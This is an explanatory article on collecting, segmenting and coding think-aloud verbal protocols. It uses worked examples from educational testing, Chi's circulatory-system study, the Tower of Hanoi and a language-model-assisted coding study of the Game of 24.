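# Segmenting and Coding Verbal Protocols, and How Far the Codes Can Be Trusted

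## What a verbal protocol is and how it becomes evidence

A verbal protocol is the transcript of what a person says while working on a task or just after finishing it. Psychologists collect protocols because most thinking is silent, and its results show little of how a person reached them. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) describes studies in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked expert chess players to think aloud while choosing the next move in positions from unfamiliar games. Designers of surveys, software and school tests have since adapted the method.

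Recorded speech becomes evidence only after a researcher turns it into text, cuts the text into segments, gives each segment a code (a category such as "calculates" or "checks the result"), and counts or compares the codes. Two careful researchers can do this differently with the same recording and reach different findings.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Before the real tasks begin, Ericsson and Simon recommend a few warm-up exercises, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head while speaking. Their sample of what a person might say includes "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," and "seven twenty." These fragments are close to nonsense on their own, but most of them make sense once the reader knows the problem. Four times six is twenty-four, so the person keeps the 4 and carries the 2. Four times three is twelve, and the extra 2 makes fourteen, which gives a first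 partial product of 144. The second is 720, and the two add up to 864.

Even for a problem as small as 36 times 24, the protocol is incomplete. Someone who multiplies 36 by 4 and then by 20 passes through the same numbers as someone who multiplies 24 by 6 and then by 30. Both carry a 2, get 14, and reach 144 and then 720, so we can't tell from the words which method the person used. Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that thinking aloud often leaves a rather incomplete record of the knowledge and processes behind a good performance. Their remedy is a task analysis, which sets out the different methods and sequences of thought that could lead a person with given knowledge to a solution. For this product, the list would include a shortcut or two, such as multiplying 25 by 36 and subtracting 36.

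The fragments are a sign that the method is working. The speaker's attention is on the multiplication, so sentences trail off and slips go uncorrected. An explanation given on request is different. Asked afterwards how they got 864, the person may reply, "I multiplied 36 by 4 and then by 20, and added them up," which is grammatical, complete and made for a listener. Jacqueline Leighton gives the similar example of a student who reports having set up an equation and solved for the unknown, in her chapter of *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (edited by Ercikan and Pellegrino, 2017). In her view, this report only summarizes how the student thinks the solution went, and it may not match what the student did.

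Asking people to explain their thinking during a task also changes the task. To explain a thought, people have to unpack it and check that a listener could follow, and Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes them towards orderly strategies that are easier to communicate. Performance often changes as a result, mostly for the better. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1994 experiment by Michelene Chi and colleagues, in which students prompted to explain material to themselves recalled and understood it better than a control group. This effect is useful for teaching, but researchers who want to know how students work unprompted have to avoid it.

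Ericsson and Simon say that plain thinking aloud does not change how people think, provided the researcher gives the right instructions, and they cite more than 30 studies in the 1993 edition of their book on the method. But they are the method's leading advocates, and people who work in silence leave no transcript, so any comparison with silent work has to rely on outward signs such as accuracy. Their best-known critics, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, argued in 1977 that people asked about their own minds mostly offer theories about why they acted as they did. Ericsson and Simon answered that accuracy depends on how the researcher elicits the report. Leighton retells one of their cases, a 1962 study that had seemed to show that people sorting cards stated rules unconnected with their actual sorting. A year later, Dulany and O'Connell found that the participants had misunderstood the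 rules as the original study defined them. With that cleared up, participants correctly described the rule behind their sorting in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is good evidence that such reports are accurate for card sorting, where one simple rule governs every trial, but weaker evidence for tasks with many possible routes.

This dispute led to a rather strict routine. The researcher tells participants to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind. After about ten seconds of silence, the researcher says "keep talking," which is nearly the only interruption allowed. Leighton also advises interviewers to mention that they are not experts in the subject, which may calm a nervous participant. Austin and Delaney (1998), in *Protocol Analysis as a Tool for Behavior Analysis*, warn in particular against asking people to reflect on the causes of their own behavior.

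Many studies that go by the name of "think-aloud" depart from this routine. Arieli-Attali, Katz and Cayton-Hodges (2023), in *The Many Faces of Cognitive Labs in Educational Measurement*, sort what test developers call cognitive labs, sessions in which someone works through test questions in front of an observer, into four techniques:

- uninterrupted thinking aloud
- a cognitive interview, in which the interviewer breaks in with questions
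- retrospective probing, in which the questions come afterwards
- usability testing of a computer interface, which mixes the previous two

They conclude that only uninterrupted thinking aloud traces authentic thought processes, and then only "to a certain extent." The other methods are good for finding out that a question is confusing. Leighton complains that investigators often cite Ericsson and Simon but then question participants after the fact, so citing their book doesn't guarantee that a study followed their procedure.

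### Why test developers collect protocols

A mathematics item in Leighton's chapter shows why verbal protocols are needed. A recipe calls for 2½ cups of cocoa to serve 4 people, and Molly wants to know how many cups she needs for 60 children. The options are 10, 15, 24 and 37.5. One student divides 60 by 4, gets 15 batches, and multiplies by 2½. Another works out the cocoa per child. A third notices that 2½ cups among four people is more than half a cup each, so 60 children need more than 30 cups, and picks the only option above 30. A fourth guesses. All four choose 37.5 and earn the same mark, although a teacher would draw different conclusions about each.

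Ercikan and Pellegrino define response processes as the thoughts, strategies, approaches and behaviors of test-takers as they read, interpret and work out answers to a task. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guideline in the United States, is published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its 2014 edition defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores." It lists response processes as one of five sources of validity evidence, along with test content, the internal structure of the test, relations with other variables and the consequences of testing. Response-process evidence concerns the fit between the construct, which is the characteristic the test should measure, and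 what test-takers actually do when they respond.

Response processes became a category of validity evidence fairly recently. Padilla and Benítez found no such category in the 1954, 1966 and 1974 editions of the *Standards*. The 1985 edition included individual response processes under construct validity, and the 1999 edition was the first to make them an explicit, separate source of evidence. The definition may change again, since the three organizations behind the *Standards* have named a committee to revise the 2014 edition (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024).

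How much a test developer needs this evidence depends on what they claim the test measures. Notes to a slide presentation from NAGB, the board that oversees the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, give the example of a test that supposedly measures higher-order thinking. Its developers would have to show that test takers do more than recall something from memory. A high score cannot show this, because recall may produce the same answers. Slides from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015) describe the main threat as a mismatch between the processes the designers intended and those the items evoke. Michael Kane and Robert Mislevy, in their chapter of the Ercikan and Pellegrino volume, extend the argument to broad abilities such as reading, for which nobody has a full step-by-step model. Developers can still check that reading scores depend on skills such as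 word recognition and syntax, and not on what students already knew about the passage.

*The cognitive processes elicited by L2 listening test tasks* applied such a check to English listening tests in German schools. From a group of 121 students, 18 aged 14 to 16 thought aloud while answering multiple-choice questions and also gave recall interviews. The researchers separated listening comprehension processes from other processes and examined how much each contributed to correct answers. The tests generally worked as intended, but a few items prompted test-taking strategies that compromised the measurement. The scores alone could not have revealed this, since the answers were correct.

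Asking people to explain their answers can do part of the job with less effort. For *summary of validation interviews*, an interviewer took 13 university students through a mathematics test one question at a time, asking after each whether the wording was unclear and how they had chosen their answer. The interview notes list the correctness of the answer and the quality of the reasoning separately, for example as "correct" and "reasoning: acceptable." This is enough to catch a badly worded question or a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of the steps a student took, for the reasons Leighton gives.

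Ercikan and Pellegrino note that developers still rarely use response-process data to validate tests, in part because few people are trained to do so. They also caution that this evidence supports a claim to a greater or lesser degree rather than settling whether it is true.

### From recording to conclusion

Suppose a student is recorded saying this while working on the cocoa item: "Okay, sixty kids, and it's for four. Sixty divided by four, fifteen. Fifteen. No, wait, that's how many times she makes it. So two and a half times fifteen, thirty, thirty-seven and a half." Turning these few seconds of speech into a published finding takes several steps, and someone has to decide something at each one.

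Before the student speaks, the researcher chooses the task, the instructions, the participants and the recording equipment. Leighton recommends tasks that are moderately difficult for the group being studied, because these require deliberate processing that people can put into words. Work by Leighton and colleagues in 2009 suggests that students at different levels of ability organize their knowledge and skills differently, so researchers may learn little about the rest from recordings of strong students alone. A sound recording will also miss a sum that the student writes down without comment.

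Then someone has to type out the recording. Think-aloud studies tend to be small. Leighton's explanation is that researchers interview one person at a time, and each person produces a great deal of material that is slow to collect, analyze and interpret. The transcriber also has to decide how much to keep. One who tidies up might write "sixty divided by four is fifteen, times two and a half is thirty-seven and a half." This keeps the arithmetic but drops the repeated "fifteen" and the "no, wait," which are the only signs that the student nearly settled for 15, one of the wrong options.

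Next the analyst divides the transcript into segments, each of which will receive one code. "Sixty divided by four, fifteen" could be one segment (a calculation) or two (a decision to divide, then the division). The size of the segments, called the grain size, affects every number computed later.

Coding requires a list of categories. One source is a cognitive model, an explicit account of the knowledge and steps that a person should need for the task. *Technical Report # 08-09* (2016), for instance, contains a model for dividing fractions, with eleven attributes in a hierarchy that leads up to mastery. Leighton offers a simpler one for the cocoa item, with five components: identify the problem, identify what is known, make a plan, carry it out, verify the answer. Other researchers build their categories from the transcripts. Either way, coders must then fit the speaker's words to the categories.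 One coder might label "No, wait, that's how many times she makes it" as verification. Another might label it as identifying the problem, because the student is also working out what the question asks, and a third might call it a repair to the plan. Leighton asks for at least two trained raters and a measure of how well they agree.

The analyst then turns the codes into counts or patterns. In Leighton's scheme, a rater can score each component 0, 1 or 2 for no, partial or complete alignment with the model, or give the whole protocol a single rating. The order of steps may matter too. Her model puts verification last, but this student checks halfway through and never checks 37.5, so the rater must decide whether that earns a 0, 1 or 2. An analyst who counts codes must also decide whether to compare totals or proportions, because a talkative student produces more segments than a quiet one.

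The last step is to draw a conclusion from the codes. Kane and Mislevy describe a 1998 study in which Katz, Martinez, Sheehan and Tatsuoka had people think aloud while solving architectural design problems, then coded what they said against the skills the researchers had assigned to each problem. Seventy-one percent of the verbalizations matched. Kane and Mislevy count this as confirmation that people were solving the problems as the theory proposed. It is certainly some support, but no rule sets how high the figure should be. The other 29 percent might come from people who used a different method, or from people who used the expected method but described it badly, and these possibilities have different implications for the test.

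Researchers now also divide and code the reasoning traces of language models, which are programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. It may run from a few lines to many pages and often contains partial calculations, restatements of the question and corrections. Researchers disagree about whether a trace reflects the process behind the answer.

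## Dividing a transcript into segments

Each segment receives one code and counts as one unit in the analysis, so a finding such as "20 percent of this student's segments were checks" depends partly on how someone divided the transcript. Speech isn't already divided into segments, and the transcriber adds even the full stops.

The student who worked out how much cocoa was needed for sixty children said, "Okay, sixty kids, and it's for four. Sixty divided by four, fifteen. Fifteen. No, wait, that's how many times she makes it. So two and a half times fifteen, thirty, thirty-seven and a half." An analyst could segment these few seconds of speech in at least seven ways.

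| Unit | What counts as one | Number in the cocoa transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | a few words between short breaks | 12, cutting at every comma and full stop |
| Proposition | a single claim that could be true or false | 5, or 6 if "thirty" is a claim of its own |
| Sentence | whatever the transcriber closed with a full stop | 5 |
| Idea | one point, in however many words | about 3 |
| Reasoning chain | a conclusion together with the grounds for it | 2 |
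| Episode | a run of talk belonging to one step of the cognitive model | 4 |
| Whole solution | everything the student says about the item | 1 |

The four episodes follow Leighton's model for this item, in which the student identifies what is known, calculates, verifies, and calculates again. Other analysts could reasonably get different numbers of ideas, chains and episodes, though almost all would agree on the number of commas.

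Geisler and Swarts, in *Segmenting the Data*, compare choosing a unit to dividing up a line of passing cats and dogs. Coding is easy when each segment holds one animal. When the cuts are too close together, a coder who sees only part of an animal has to guess, and nobody can tell whether two neighbouring pieces are one cat or two. When the cuts are too far apart, a cat and a dog share a segment and no single code fits. The rule "if there is a cat anywhere, code it as a cat" would catch every cat but undercount the dogs.

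In the cocoa transcript, "thirty" is too small to be a segment, because on its own it could be a partial product or a wrong answer. The whole solution is too large a segment for studying when students check their work, because this student calculates, has doubts and recovers within it. It would be fine for a rater who only wants to judge how well the whole protocol fits the model.

### Boundaries set by form and by meaning

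An analyst can divide a transcript by form or by meaning. Boundaries of form go wherever something visible or audible happens, such as a pause, a full stop, a change of speaker or an equation. Boundaries of meaning go where the topic changes, where the student gets stuck (an impasse), or where an argument reaches its conclusion, and finding them requires understanding what the speaker is talking about. Segmenting by form is faster, and a second person following the same rule should get nearly the same segments. Segmenting by meaning often comes closer to the units in which people think.

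For spoken protocols, van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994), in *The Think Aloud Method*, recommend using both pauses and grammar to divide the transcript, since speakers usually pause between phrases. In their experience, people who segment a transcript while listening to the recording agree well with one another, while those with only the written text find the work harder and agree less. Segmenting requires no knowledge of the task or the cognitive model, so van Someren and colleagues are willing to treat a segmented protocol as raw data, like a thermometer reading, whereas a coded protocol already contains interpretation.

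Grammar alone often fails to divide this kind of speech. A common grammatical unit is the t-unit, a main clause with any subordinate clauses attached to it. Geisler and Swarts look for the first verb that has a tense and its own subject, then for the next such verb, and cut between them if the second clause can stand alone. "I ran to the store because we needed flour" is one t-unit. Without the "because," it would be two. This works well on ordinary prose, but the cocoa transcript has only two main clauses, "it's for four" and "that's how many times she makes it." The arithmetic, which is most of the solution, has none. The analyst needs an extra rule for fragments or has to go back to the recording and divide the speech at the pauses.

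An analyst can sometimes use a speaker's wording to find where the topic changes. Geisler and Swarts show this with a speaker who describes how they look for research papers. The speaker mentions keywords in the second clause, and the next few clauses refer back to them with "several," "one" and "they," and then "the keywords." In the eighth clause the speaker turns to "the papers," and a new topic begins. By following the pronouns and the word "the," an analyst can find this break without relying on a general sense that the topic has changed. The method still requires some judgment. Two clauses later the speaker talks briefly about abstracts before returning to papers, and one analyst might start a new segment there while another continues the current one.

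A rule of form can also change what the researcher is counting. Geisler and Swarts mention a 2009 study by Morris, who first defined a joke as a set of comments organized around one target. Applying this definition took a great deal of judgment, so Morris switched to comments that made the audience laugh. Almost anyone can identify laughter, but the new definition leaves out every joke that nobody laughed at. That may not matter in a study of successful comedy, but it would matter a lot in a study of how often people try to be funny.

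Analysts can also use both kinds of boundary, one after the other. In a 1990 study, Ronald Hamel had architects think aloud while designing a play facility for children. Van Someren and colleagues reprint part of one protocol, in which the architect is deciding how to provide water. In 14 lines he considers using a shack, thinks about a tap and what would be handier, sketches a water tub, works out how the water would run, and imagines the children getting soaked. Hamel coded one line as estimating how parts of the design might combine, three as analyzing what the facility needs, five as carrying out the design, and five as evaluating it. In this excerpt, lines with the same code are adjacent, so they also form four episodes.

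Evaluation makes up 5 of 14 units (36 percent) when the transcript is divided into lines, and 1 of 4 (25 percent) when it is divided into episodes. Both figures are correct, but the first is a share of the talk and the second is a share of the phases the architect went through. The choice of unit matters more for questions about order. The 14 lines have 13 transitions between them, and the code stays the same in 10. The four episodes have three transitions, and the code changes at each one. Episodes are therefore better for studying whether architects evaluate a design after carrying it out, because most transitions between lines only show someone continuing the same activity.

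Van Someren and colleagues point out that grouping lines into episodes is a different kind of work from cutting the lines. A model might have a step called "compute the average," for example, which a person talks through in several segments. The analyst has to know the model to see that those segments belong together, so the grouping is strictly part of coding. They advise doing it in a separate pass through the data. This order is also practical because an analyst can merge small segments later, but has to go back to the transcript to split large ones.

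### One explanation at two grain sizes

In a 1994 self-explanation experiment, Chi and colleagues compared two grain sizes for segmenting the same speech. Fourteen eighth-grade students read 101 sentences about the human circulatory system, each printed on its own sheet, and explained aloud what each one meant. Explaining is different from thinking aloud, but dividing the talk into segments poses the same problem. Chi and colleagues wanted to count inferences, meaning statements that went beyond the text. They excluded paraphrases and students' remarks about their own understanding.

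One student had just read that tissues need more oxygen during strenuous exercise. Her explanation ran to three short pieces.

| What the student said | Fine coding, by proposition | Coarse coding |
|---|---|---|
| "During exercise, the tissues, um, are used more," | Exercise makes more use of the tissues (1 inference) | none |
| "and since they are used more, they need more oxygen and nutrients." | More use means more need for oxygen (1 inference) | none |
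| "And um the blood, blood's transporting it … to them." | The blood's purpose is to carry oxygen and nutrients to the tissues (1 inference) | The same inference (1) |
| Total | 3 | 1 |

For the coarse coding, a member of the project read the explanation as a whole and recorded an inference wherever they felt the student had produced a new piece of knowledge. For the fine coding, another member cut everything the students said into pieces of roughly one proposition, then decided whether each piece was an inference and, if not, whether it was part of a larger one. The fine coding took an extra 200 hours of work.

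To compare the results of the two codings, Chi and colleagues took the four students who had produced the most inferences and four from near the bottom of the ranking. They left out the two lowest, one of whom had an unusual score on a general achievement test and the other no score. With the coarse coding, the high group averaged 87 inferences and the low group 29. With the fine coding, the averages were 117 and 60. Both differences were statistically significant, and they concluded that the overall pattern was largely the same and that each coding served as a check on the other.

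They then used the coarse coding for most of their analyses, because it took less work and an inference of that size made more intuitive sense as a piece of new knowledge. They were also concerned about validity, since the fine coding sometimes counted things that their own definition excluded. In the example, they regarded the first piece as a matter of understanding the sentence and the second as redundant. The second judgment is arguable, since the student gives a reason for the extra oxygen (the tissues are doing more) that was missing from the sentence she had read. But the third piece clearly adds the most, and it is the one both codings counted.

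The two codings support the claim that the high group made more inferences at either grain size, but they don't establish how many more. The group's lead shrank from three times as many inferences to about twice as many. This may be partly because the researchers chose the eight students by their number of inferences, apparently using the coarse count, which would tend to exaggerate the gap on that count. Different people also did the two codings, so we can't attribute the change to grain size alone. In other studies, changing the grain size has altered the conclusion itself.

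### Matching the grain to the question

Chi has also studied how children reason about unfamiliar dinosaurs. Suppose a child looks at a picture of one and says, "He's got sharp teeth, so he eats meat. And his back legs are big, so he'd be fast." If the researcher wants to know what children notice in the picture, the proposition is a good unit. Two of the child's propositions are about visible features, the teeth and the legs, and the other two are about diet and speed, which the picture doesn't show.

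If the researcher wants to know whether children can work out facts they cannot see, propositions are too small to use as segments. Cutting at each "so" leaves "he eats meat" on its own, and a coder can't tell whether the child inferred it, remembered it or guessed. The link between the teeth and the meat is the evidence of reasoning, so the segment has to contain both. With segments of this size, the child has produced two reasoning chains, while another child who says "sharp teeth, long tail, big legs, spikes" has produced none, despite noticing more features.

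A researcher might also ask whether the child treats the new animal as a member of a family the child already knows, such as the large meat-eaters. A single chain may not be enough to answer this, because meat-eating and speed could each be a separate guess. The researcher would have to check whether everything the child says about that dinosaur is coherent. Geisler and Swarts's general rule is to find the unit where the phenomenon "lives," which in practice means reading some transcripts with the question in mind before choosing a unit.

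Segmenting by sentence gives higher counts to people who talk a lot, although it lets a computer do the counting. One of Chi's students was explaining the septum, the wall between the two sides of the heart. She called it a divider, repeated what the text said about the lungs and the body, compared it to a wall, and said twice that it keeps the blood from getting mixed up. Chi and colleagues counted two inferences, that the blood on the two sides doesn't mix and that the septum is solid like a wall. A quieter student who said only "it's a wall, so the blood can't mix" could have been credited with the same two inferences, but with far fewer sentences.

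A researcher can correct for this by dividing by the total amount of talk. Chi and colleagues did so with their fine coding, which covered everything the students said. The high group produced 650 propositions on average and the low group 439. The difference was not statistically significant, but with four students in each group that is weak evidence that the groups were equally talkative. Inferences made up 18 percent of the high group's propositions and 14 percent of the low group's. The high group therefore made about twice as many inferences, but its proportion of inferences was only about a third higher. Chi and colleagues said only that this was "at least suggestive" that the high group was not just talking more.

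A student who repeats an inference three times or wanders off the subject lowers the proportion of talk that counts as inference without having understood any less. Off-task remarks in van Someren and colleagues include a reminder to call a friend and a complaint that talking so much is tiring. Including such remarks in the total affects every percentage, so researchers should state whether they counted them. Counting distinct ideas and ignoring repeats, as Chi's coarse coding did, avoids much of the problem but requires more judgment about when two statements express the same idea.

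### Segmenting first, or searching

Geisler and Swarts argue that analysts should segment the entire body of data before coding any of it. In much qualitative research, analysts do both at once, highlighting a passage that seems to be about something and labeling it. They then have to decide where a topic starts and ends while also deciding what the topic is, which is a heavy mental load and leads coders to differ. When the boundaries are already fixed, the coder only has to decide whether a given segment belongs in a given category, and a disagreement between two coders is easy to interpret.

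Fixed segments also make percentages easier to understand. If 20 percent of a person's excerpts are about fashion, but one excerpt is a few sentences long and another runs to two pages, the percentage gives little idea of how much of the conversation was about fashion. Geisler and Swarts work through a similar problem with a travel writer's advice on internet security. They were looking for modals, their term for expressions of certainty or obligation such as "should," "will" and "if." When they started a new segment at each modal, the segments ranged from 4 to 106 words and every segment contained one modal. When they cut the text into clauses instead, they found a large difference that the first method had hidden, with modals in 5 of 7 clauses in one passage and 5 of 25 in another.

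Geisler and Swarts acknowledge that their approach is awkward because the unit should fit the coding scheme, but analysts often segment before they have worked the scheme out. Geisler and Swarts suggest starting with clear cases. Someone studying negotiation by email would find a few negotiations that succeeded, failed or dragged on, note where each began and ended, and choose a unit to match. This already involves some informal coding. Segmenting first lets the coder judge boundaries and categories separately, but someone still needs an idea of the categories before segmenting begins.

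Segmenting the transcript first helps very little with some questions. Chi and colleagues also wanted to know how each student pictured the circulatory system as a whole. Asked about arteries before reading the text, one student said that they carry clean blood from the heart to the body, that the used blood returns through the veins, and that the heart then cleans it again. Other students gave such information in pieces, some of which conflicted. The researchers searched two parts of each interview, in which students explained 23 terms and drew the path of the blood, and pulled out every relevant statement. They used these statements to diagram the system as each student seemed to understand it, including its connections and mistakes. No segment of a fixed size would reliably contain that whole picture, and counting segments about veins would not have shown whether a student thought the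 heart cleans the blood.

Searching is also quicker, and sometimes it is all the researcher needs. Van Someren and colleagues note that people who build computer systems from an expert's knowledge usually link pieces of a protocol directly to parts of their model, without a coding scheme. These builders want to find out what the expert knows, and one clear statement may be enough.

Searching a transcript without first dividing it into segments leaves no record of the passages the analyst passed over. If a passage has no mark, a reader can't tell whether the analyst rejected it or missed it. There is also no total number of segments, so the analyst can't calculate what proportion fit a code. Chi's coarse coding had this problem because the coder marked only inferences. The researchers couldn't say how much each student had talked until they did the slower coding, which took 200 more hours.

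## Building a coding scheme from a cognitive model

Researchers get their codes in two main ways. They can write down, step by step, how a person might solve the task and take the codes from that account, or they can start from the transcripts and refine the codes as they read. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the first approach, called protocol analysis, famous with the studies of problem solving they collected in a 1972 book. Michelene Chi calls the second approach verbal analysis and uses it mainly to study what people know.

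### Mapping speech onto a puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi is a good puzzle for illustrating protocol analysis because an analyst can list every position. Three discs of different sizes sit on peg A with the largest at the bottom, and pegs B and C are empty. The player has to move the whole stack to C, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

The analyst starts with the problem space, which is all the states the puzzle can be in and the moves between them. Each disc can be on any of three pegs, and the size rule settles the order of discs on a peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. Each state is written as three letters, for the pegs of the small, medium and large discs in that order. The puzzle starts at AAA and ends at CCC. When the whole stack is on one peg, only the small disc can move, so there are two legal moves. Each of the other 24 states has three.

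Each move code names a disc and the peg it moves to, such as "small to B" or "medium to C", so nine codes (three discs times three pegs) cover every possible move. People also say things that don't describe a move, so the scheme needs a code for setting a goal ("I have to free the big one") and another for judging a position.

The analyst then needs a model of how people choose among the legal moves. A simple one works backwards from the goal. To get the large disc to C, the player must first put the other two on B, and to get the medium disc to B, the player must first put the small one on C. The model therefore starts with "small to C" and finishes in the minimum of seven moves. It also gives the best move from every other state, so it still makes predictions after a player has made a mistake.

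Here is an invented protocol, with the analyst's coding and the move the model would have made at each point.

| What the person says and does | Code | New state | Model's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Little one there" (B) | small to B | BAA | small to C |
| "Middle one over here" (C) | medium to C | BCA | small to C |
| "And that goes on top" | small to C | CCA | small to A |
| "Oh. Now the big one can't get there." | judges position | CCA | |
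| "Little one back" (A) | small to A | ACA | small to A |
| "Middle one" (B) | medium to B | ABA | medium to B |
| "On top again" | small to B | BBA | small to B |
| "Now the big one" (C) | large to C | BBC | large to C |
| Three moves in silence | small to A, medium to C, small to C | CCC | the same three moves |

The words alone would not be enough to code this protocol. "There" and "over here" could mean any peg, and the person says nothing during the last three moves. Van Someren and colleagues suggest typing the person's actions in a separate column next to the speech.

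The person made ten moves, and the model would have made the same move in seven of the ten states. Someone choosing at random among the legal moves in those states would agree with the model 3.5 times on average, since AAA has two legal moves and each of the other nine states has three. The model does a good deal better than chance, but the total doesn't show that all three mismatches come at the start. The person's "Oh" explains them. The person had the right idea, to get the two smaller discs out of the way, but put them on the peg that the large disc needed.

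Van Someren and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mismatch between a protocol and a model. The person may do something the model has no step for. Early in his study of architects, Ronald Hamel found that his model had no category for their remarks about how the building should look. The model may also predict a step that is missing from the protocol. In the Hanoi model, a player sets a goal for the medium disc before touching the small one, but this player never mentions such a goal. Finally, the person may take the model's steps in an order it doesn't predict, as in the first three moves here.

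### From the steps of a model to codes

Most tasks are less tidy than the Tower of Hanoi, so the researcher has to work out what people will say at each step in the model. Van Someren and colleagues give the example of people who solve arithmetic word problems by trying out numbers. The model has a step called "guessing," and the coding scheme lists the kinds of statement that should indicate it, such as "Maybe it is X," "Could it be X?" and "Let's try X."

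People are unlikely to voice some steps in the model. For example, a student may recognize that a word problem is about losing something, but the thought passes quickly and has no standard name, so van Someren and colleagues would mark it in the scheme as something that may not appear in the protocol. They also advise collecting a few pilot protocols first, because psychologists rarely know enough to predict people's wording. A scheme that starts from a model therefore still takes some of its vocabulary from data.

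A coding scheme needs to cover every step of the model that the researcher can expect to hear, but not everything people say. When a remark about the task fits no code, the model may have missed part of the process. A researcher who invents a new code for every such remark will cover them all but won't be able to see where the model went wrong. Off-task remarks can go in a category for irrelevant comments.

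In 1971 Waterman and Newell proposed having a computer do the coding. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each state is the set of numbers still available, and each operation leads to a new state. A player with 1, 1, 4 and 6 who says "four times six" moves to 1, 1 and 24. A player who asks "Can I make 12?" is setting a subgoal, which the researchers drew as a line running backwards from the goal.

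They recruited 640 people to think aloud and kept 4,947 usable recordings. Language models then turned each transcript into a graph of the player's search. Two of the researchers also coded 50 transcripts by hand, which took each researcher an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes. At that pace, the full set would have taken 816 hours, whereas the best language model took under two hours and cost $74. All seven models tested agreed with the human coders less than the two humans agreed with each other, although the best came fairly close.

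A well-defined problem space helps catch some coding errors. The researchers' software checked each graph for mistakes, such as using a number the player no longer had, and sent faulty graphs back to the language model for correction up to five times. This check can't catch a legal step in the graph that the player never took.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Only 9 percent of the recordings contained a subgoal, perhaps because people rarely work backwards from 24, or because they often do so without saying it.

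### Can a model fail?

Chi objects to protocol analysis because a researcher can always adjust the model until it fits. The Hanoi example shows how easy this is. Suppose the analyst replaces the first model with one in which the player moves the two smaller discs as a pair to either free peg, then shifts them to the other peg if the large disc is stuck. All ten moves now fit, because the new model allows the pair to go to C first and then to B. The only loss is the prediction for the first move, where the new model accepts both legal options.

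The new model may well be better, but the protocol that prompted it can't also be evidence for it, because the analyst wrote the model to match that protocol.

The usual reply to Chi is that a model can be shown to be wrong if the researcher settles it before trying it on new protocols. Under the new Hanoi model, players notice the wrong peg only when the large disc is stuck. If the next player moves the small disc to B and immediately says, "No, the other one," that is evidence against the model. This reply works only if the researcher reports the failure instead of adjusting the model again. The model also has to rule out some kinds of behavior. Van Someren and colleagues point out that a model allowing many kinds of behavior has less predictive power than one allowing few.

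Hamel's study of architects shows what to check when a model is reported to fit protocols. In his 12 protocols, 2,818 of the 2,829 transitions from one step to the next (99.6 percent) followed his model. However, van Someren and colleagues don't make clear whether he had used any of these protocols to revise the model. The protocols also averaged about 236 transitions per architect, in sessions of at most two hours, so the units were probably small. In the excerpt about the water tub, the architect mostly carried on with the same activity from one line to the next, which almost any model would allow. A more demanding test would count only changes of activity, and would also count how many of the possible changes the model ruled out.

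Verbal analysis doesn't require a model of the whole process. The researcher develops codes on the transcripts, counts them and tests whether the counts differ between groups, as Chi and colleagues did when they compared students who made many inferences about the circulatory system with students who made few. This suits questions such as how students come to understand the heart, where nobody could write out a problem space because there are no legal moves to list.

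But refining codes on the data raises a similar problem. A researcher who keeps redefining "inference" while looking at transcripts from strong and weak students may settle on a definition that happens to separate them. A similar remedy is to finish the definitions on one set of transcripts and apply them to another.

### What a usable code contains

A code needs more than a name. "Inference" seems clear until a coder has to decide whether a student has added something to a text or only reworded it, which Chi found hard. For example, the student who explained the septum called it "a divider" and then compared it to a wall. An entry for this code might look like this:

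| Part of the entry | What it might say |
|---|---|
| Definition | The student states something the text has not stated. |
| Decision rule | If swapping in synonyms turns the text into the student's statement, it is a paraphrase. If the statement needs an extra fact, it is an inference. |
| Clear examples | "It's a divider" is a paraphrase. "The blood on the two sides doesn't mix" is an inference. |
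| Borderline case | "It's like a wall" is an inference, because a divider need not be solid. |

The borderline case is the most useful line in the table. Chi and colleagues counted the solid wall as an inference, but a coder with only the definition could easily decide that "wall" is another word for "divider." Writing down the decision and the reason for it helps the next coder treat similar remarks the same way.

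*An Open-Source Analysis Schema for Identifying Software Comprehension Processes* (O'Brien, Shaft and Buckley, 2001) gives a complete example, setting out the manual used by people coding the speech of computer programmers. The manual was meant to distinguish three ways of making sense of an unfamiliar program. When the code sorts a list, for example, a programmer may expect a sort before seeing one ("I expect to see a bubble sort"), guess from a glance ("there seems to be a sort here"), or read line by line and then conclude that the lines swap two items.

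The manual allows a code only for a statement that sums up more than one line of the program. The coder then checks whether the wording suggests a guess ("probably," "a") or suggests that the programmer was already looking for something ("I expect," "the"), and whether the statement gives a conclusion after a full line-by-line build-up. The manual excludes translations of a single line into English and summaries of something the programmer has already understood, because neither counts as working out the purpose of the program's code.

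O'Brien and colleagues had eight professional programmers, four from a healthcare company and four from an insurance company, think aloud while studying a program from each field. Two coders, working independently, agreed on 108 of 113 phrases. They agreed on 85 of 89 phrases when only the harder distinction between expectations and guesses was considered.

Much of this agreement probably comes from tying the codes to particular words. But people don't choose "the" and "a" as carefully as the manual requires. If a programmer said, "I guess the sort is in here," the words "I guess" would indicate a guess while "the" would indicate an expectation, and the manual has no rule for this case.

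The study also shows that a scheme settled in advance can produce results that contradict the researchers' predictions. O'Brien and colleagues had predicted that programmers would read line by line more often in the unfamiliar field, but the coders found 4 such episodes there and 20 in the familiar field. The prediction about expectations held, with 20 episodes in the familiar field and 2 in the unfamiliar one.

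### How much surrounding text a coder may use

Ericsson and Simon recommend coding each segment locally, relying as little as possible on the segments around it, because context gives the coder expectations about the speaker that can influence the coding. Van Someren and colleagues give the example of a student who says, "the answer is 15." A coder will probably take this for another guess if the student has been confused for several minutes, but for the result of a calculation if the student has worked methodically.

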